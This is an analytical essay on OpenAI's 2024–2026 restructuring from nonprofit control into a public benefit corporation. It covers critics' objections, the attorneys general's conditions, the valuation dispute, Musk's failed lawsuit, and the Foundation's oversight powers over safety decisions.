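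More than 50 California nonprofits and community groups wrote to Bonta on 9 April, objecting that OpenAI proposed to end all nonprofit control over its core work. OpenAI's lawyers replied in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, faulting the coalition for that description and suggesting that such arguments echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Lovely is right to find the lawyers' objection to the description puzzling, because OpenAI had published a plan in which the PBC would control the business and did not abandon it until May. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, objected to the implication that its members were working with Musk.

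Not for Private Gain, a letter to both attorneys general, appeared the same month. Its signatories included ten people who had worked at OpenAI, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and law professors from Harvard, Columbia and elsewhere. They based much of their case on Altman's statements. In May 2023 he had told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its long-term mission, and had listed its safeguards. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to make those safeguards obstacles.

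It counted six in all. Under the plan, profit would no longer rank below the charitable purpose, and the attorneys general could no longer enforce a duty to that purpose on the people running the business. AGI would by default belong to the PBC instead of the nonprofit. Press reports indicated that the profit caps would end. OpenAI had not said whether the new company would retain a majority of independent directors. It also had not said whether the company would retain the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead.

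The loss of enforcement is the most serious of these, because it affects the rest. Only shareholders could then sue, and according to the letter, they would probably push the company towards higher returns.

### Whether OpenAI had to give up nonprofit control

OpenAI had a strong case that it needed much more capital. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer suggested that donors could have supplied it, and pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not believe he could raise $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The Stanford comparison rather supports Altman, since $3 billion is a small fraction of that amount. Chan Loui and Wiblin both accepted that OpenAI could not have kept up on donations alone.

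It is less certain that the capital had to come as ordinary equity. Wiblin wondered whether SoftBank or another investor might have accepted a capped return. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their May letter that "many potential investors" had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the company's governance. Lovely thinks this contradicts a Bloomberg report that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted in the October round. Both can be true, because those who invested had been promised a conversion. The demand in October is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI could have raised without that promise.

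The weakest part of OpenAI's argument is the step from issuing ordinary shares to ending nonprofit control. A company can remove its profit caps and issue conventional stock while a charity keeps the power to choose its directors, and Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI had never explained why one change required the other. The only explanation it found was OpenAI's statement that the board could not directly consider investors' interests. The letter answered that directors could already consider those interests when this served the mission, but could not put investors ahead of it.

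Chan Loui gave the best defence of the plan, though she did not endorse it. She argued that if investors refused to put in any more money while the nonprofit was in charge, OpenAI might fall behind Google or Anthropic, and the nonprofit would then control a company too weak to influence how anyone built AGI. The nonprofit's directors could reasonably prefer a large endowment to that. She stressed that they would have to show the old structure was unsustainable, and she doubted that any sum could make up for losing a position that was "not a numerical amount".

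The strength of that defence depends partly on the charity's purpose. Chan Loui relied on the 2015 certificate, which says OpenAI exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. A charity with that purpose can defend almost anything that raises money for research. Not for Private Gain quotes a version amended in April 2020, which says the purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The later text is the better guide to the directors' duties in 2024, and it meant OpenAI also had to show that the public would be better off if OpenAI, rather than a competitor, built AGI.

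According to the letter, OpenAI would struggle to show this. It cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken its promise of computing power for the safety team. It also argued that OpenAI's duty to put humanity first was what mainly distinguished it from its competitors, and that the plan would remove that duty. Some of the evidence came from press reports that OpenAI disputed or had not answered, and a poor safety record does not prove that other companies would do better. But the charity's directors had to justify the change, and the December post did not compare OpenAI with its competitors on safety.

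Public Citizen had mainly wanted the nonprofit to be paid properly, but the letter argued that no payment would be enough, because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose and money could no longer buy comparable influence over AGI. It compared the conversion to a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The analogy assumes that OpenAI's nonprofit could actually control the company, which the failed dismissal of Altman had put in doubt. The letter accepted that the existing safeguards had not been enough. It asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the conversion, remove any director who had compromised the board's decision, and ensure that the board had the independence, expertise, staff and budget to use its existing power.

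## How nonprofit control was kept, May 2025 to December 2026

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its December plan that would have ended nonprofit control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) still planned to turn the for-profit company into a PBC and replace capped profit interests with ordinary shares. But the nonprofit would now control the PBC as well as own a large stake in it. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) reported that Altman had to give up his aim of making the company independent of the nonprofit.

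Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, wrote that the directors had made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says more bluntly that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta. Either attorney general could have gone to court over the original plan, so they probably influenced the decision more than the civic leaders did. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from Musk's takeover bid. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it fend off the bid.

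Altman defended the end of the profit caps in a letter to employees. He wrote that they "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong companies in the field. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. If competition kept OpenAI's profits below the caps, removing them would cost the nonprofit little, but it would also gain investors little.

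### Choosing directors and directing the business

A week later, the campaign that had opposed the December plan responded with Not For Private Gain (2025), which called the change a possible "step in the right direction" but argued that "control" now meant something weaker. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's management company ran the business itself. A controlling shareholder normally can't do that. It elects the directors, may be able to remove them, and votes on fundamental transactions such as a merger.

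The directors it elects would also have a different legal duty, which is to balance profit against the mission. Suppose the nonprofit's board thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to release, but the PBC's directors decide that the profits outweigh the danger. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general would lose influence too, because they supervise charities and have no direct authority over how a PBC's board balances the two.

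That account of the legal duties is good, but it somewhat overstates how much they would constrain the replacements. Delaware law protects almost any informed and disinterested decision by a PBC's directors, so directors who wanted to withhold the model could safely do so. A lot would therefore depend on whom the nonprofit chose. The letter asked Bonta and Jennings to have OpenAI write a duty to put the mission first into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It also asked for a power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, or an equally strong means of enforcement.

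### The recapitalization of 28 October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. The foundation's stake implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

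Recent funding rounds had reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5%, but in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. An independent expert panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit's board alone made that decision, and investors had no claim on AGI.

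The Foundation chooses the PBC's board through Class N shares, which only it holds. These shares carry the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. The Foundation's 26% of the ordinary shares would not be enough to choose the board by ordinary voting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new shares that carry votes on directors.

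This control does not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. It could also keep its ordinary shares and give up control by giving up its Class N shares. The memorandum leaves that choice to the Foundation's directors. They must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

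Other shareholders have some power over directors as well. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, the Foundation's opponents would have to come from the other 74%, and the share of them needed is

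$$\frac{66.7}{74} \approx 0.90.$$

Microsoft alone could block such a vote, since the remaining holders have only 47%. Even if a director were removed, the Foundation would appoint the replacement. The removal power could make directors nervous about annoying investors, but investors could not easily use it to take over the company.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for about twenty commitments. The most important one requires PBC directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors deciding whether to release a dangerous model therefore can't count the revenue it would bring. On prices, acquisitions or lobbying, they still do the ordinary balancing that Delaware law requires of a PBC. The critics had asked for a mission-first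 duty covering everything, and Not For Private Gain particularly regretted that the rule did not extend to lobbying.

The second major commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of Foundation directors and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

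A resolution of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in detail, but OpenAI has not published it. OpenAI also has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". A decision to train a more capable model, or to sell one to an army, might or might not count.

The two offices started at different times. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the conversion plan. The California Attorney General's Office says Bonta's investigation lasted a year and a half. Taken literally, that means it began in late April 2024, months before OpenAI published any plan to restructure. The office may have rounded up, or it may have begun with the complaints that Public Citizen sent in January and March 2024 and turned to the restructuring later. OpenAI reports only "nearly a year" of dialogue with the two offices, which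 would have begun around the time of its December 2024 post.

### The dispute over value

Reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, so the $130 billion it received looks like a large improvement. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the charity had lost over $250 billion. For that to be right when it had just received $130 billion, its old rights must have been worth at least

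$$130 + 250 = 380 \text{ billion dollars},$$

or about 76% of a company valued at $500 billion.

That figure is high but not absurd, because the nonprofit had owned all profits above the caps. In a hypothetical example Rob Wiblin used in 2024, OpenAI has a small chance of making $100 trillion. A 0.38% chance would be enough to make the nonprofit's claim worth $380 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate properly, because the company has never disclosed the caps as they stood in 2025. The $500 billion valuation is also a questionable basis for the estimate, since investors who bought at that valuation could already expect the caps to be removed.

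The attorneys general examined the price. Delaware's Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California's Bonta, in agreeing not to object, relied partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum gives a value for the old profit rights.

In place of those rights the Foundation received a warrant, a contract that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That requires growth of

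$$10^{1/15} - 1 \approx 16.6\%$$

a year. OpenAI has promised "significant additional equity" in that case without saying how much. The warrant restores some of the nonprofit's claim on extreme success, but it pays nothing if the price rises ninefold. Not For Private Gain also worried that it gives the Foundation, whose committee can halt releases, a financial reason to prefer speed.

The Foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in a New York Times report of 1 December 2026, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The nonprofit had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand. A later funding round raised the stake's value to over $180 billion,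 according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*.

The $167 billion is the value of what the charity owns, so it does not refute Mowshowitz's estimate of what the charity gave up. The charity could have sold too cheaply even if it became the richest in the United States.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little of the money. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks, but gave no timetable. The Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A private foundation of its size would have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, or roughly $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

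### Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit could still have undone all this. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission, and of enriching themselves in the process. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he sought Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages from the defendants, including Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had placed no conditions on his donations.

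After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk filed in August 2024, so the jury evidently thought he had grounds to sue before August 2021, when OpenAI was still a capped-profit company, four years before the recapitalization.

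Nobody therefore ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not endorse the recapitalization. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", and said he thought the evidence favoured his client. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk had announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, having said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

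### How the Foundation has used its power

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) the day after the recapitalization that nonprofit control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Kolter supplied some evidence at Musk's trial. He testified that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its questions or requests for data had held up a release on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

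His testimony counts against Weissman's strongest claim. It is less useful for judging the new structure, because the committee already had its powers in September 2024 and the two delays may have happened under the old structure. The public does not know when they took place, which models they affected or how long they lasted. Requests that nobody resists also show little about the committee's real strength. A better test would be whether it could refuse a release that the company badly wanted.

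Most doubts about the Foundation's independence concern who sits on its board. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, Altman included. As Foundation directors, they must judge their own work on the PBC's board and decide whether to keep themselves on it. OpenAI argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance", which is a fair point about running a company smoothly, but the overlap weakens the one power that the Class N shares were meant to protect. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

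Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September. The campaign is a long-standing critic, and on several points it had to presume compliance because OpenAI had published nothing. Its findings on the main commitments were:

| Commitment | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove PBC directors | Compliant |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the certificate, but recent incidents raise doubts about practice |
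| The committee can halt releases | Compliant, on the strength of Kolter's testimony |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | Potentially noncompliant; the agreement is not public |
| A majority of PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant, because of directors' business ties |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | No one named yet; the deadline was late October |
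| The PBC reports publicly each year on its mission | No report yet; the first was due soon |

Staffing is the most practical of these concerns. A committee with the right to stop a release needs people who can tell it, independently of the company, when to do so. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not be his full view of the Foundation's role.

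OpenAI has not updated its written safety policy either. Its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident involving its own models, and the public does not know whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to it.

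### Plans for a stock listing, and Altman's shares

JBizNews, a minor outlet, reported in *OpenAI Lost Nearly $39 Billion Last Year* (2026) that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. The article also cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, which helps explain why it wanted to raise money from public investors. JBizNews expected the listing later that year. By September, press reports gave a date of 2027 or sooner, and OpenAI was still a private company in early December.

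Bracy and Aguilar write that a listing would make OpenAI the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. Buyers could not choose the company's directors, and the company would have to ignore their financial interests when making safety decisions. Their coalition of more than 50 groups has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, to make OpenAI fully disclose those risks. California's attorney general has also confirmed to them that his office is investigating OpenAI. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Under the California memorandum, the PBC could not weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's written approval, but most of the people giving that approval also sit on the PBC's board.

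Going public would make it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. At a $1 trillion valuation, they would need $20 billion worth of shares to sue if OpenAI were private, but only $2 million worth if it were listed.

OpenAI's breakdown of ownership at the closing of the recapitalization does not show whether Altman has equity. It lists no separate stake for him, and any shares he held would be part of the 47% belonging to employees and investors, which OpenAI does not divide further. A public prospectus would show this, because US securities rules require a company to disclose the shares that its directors and chief executive own.
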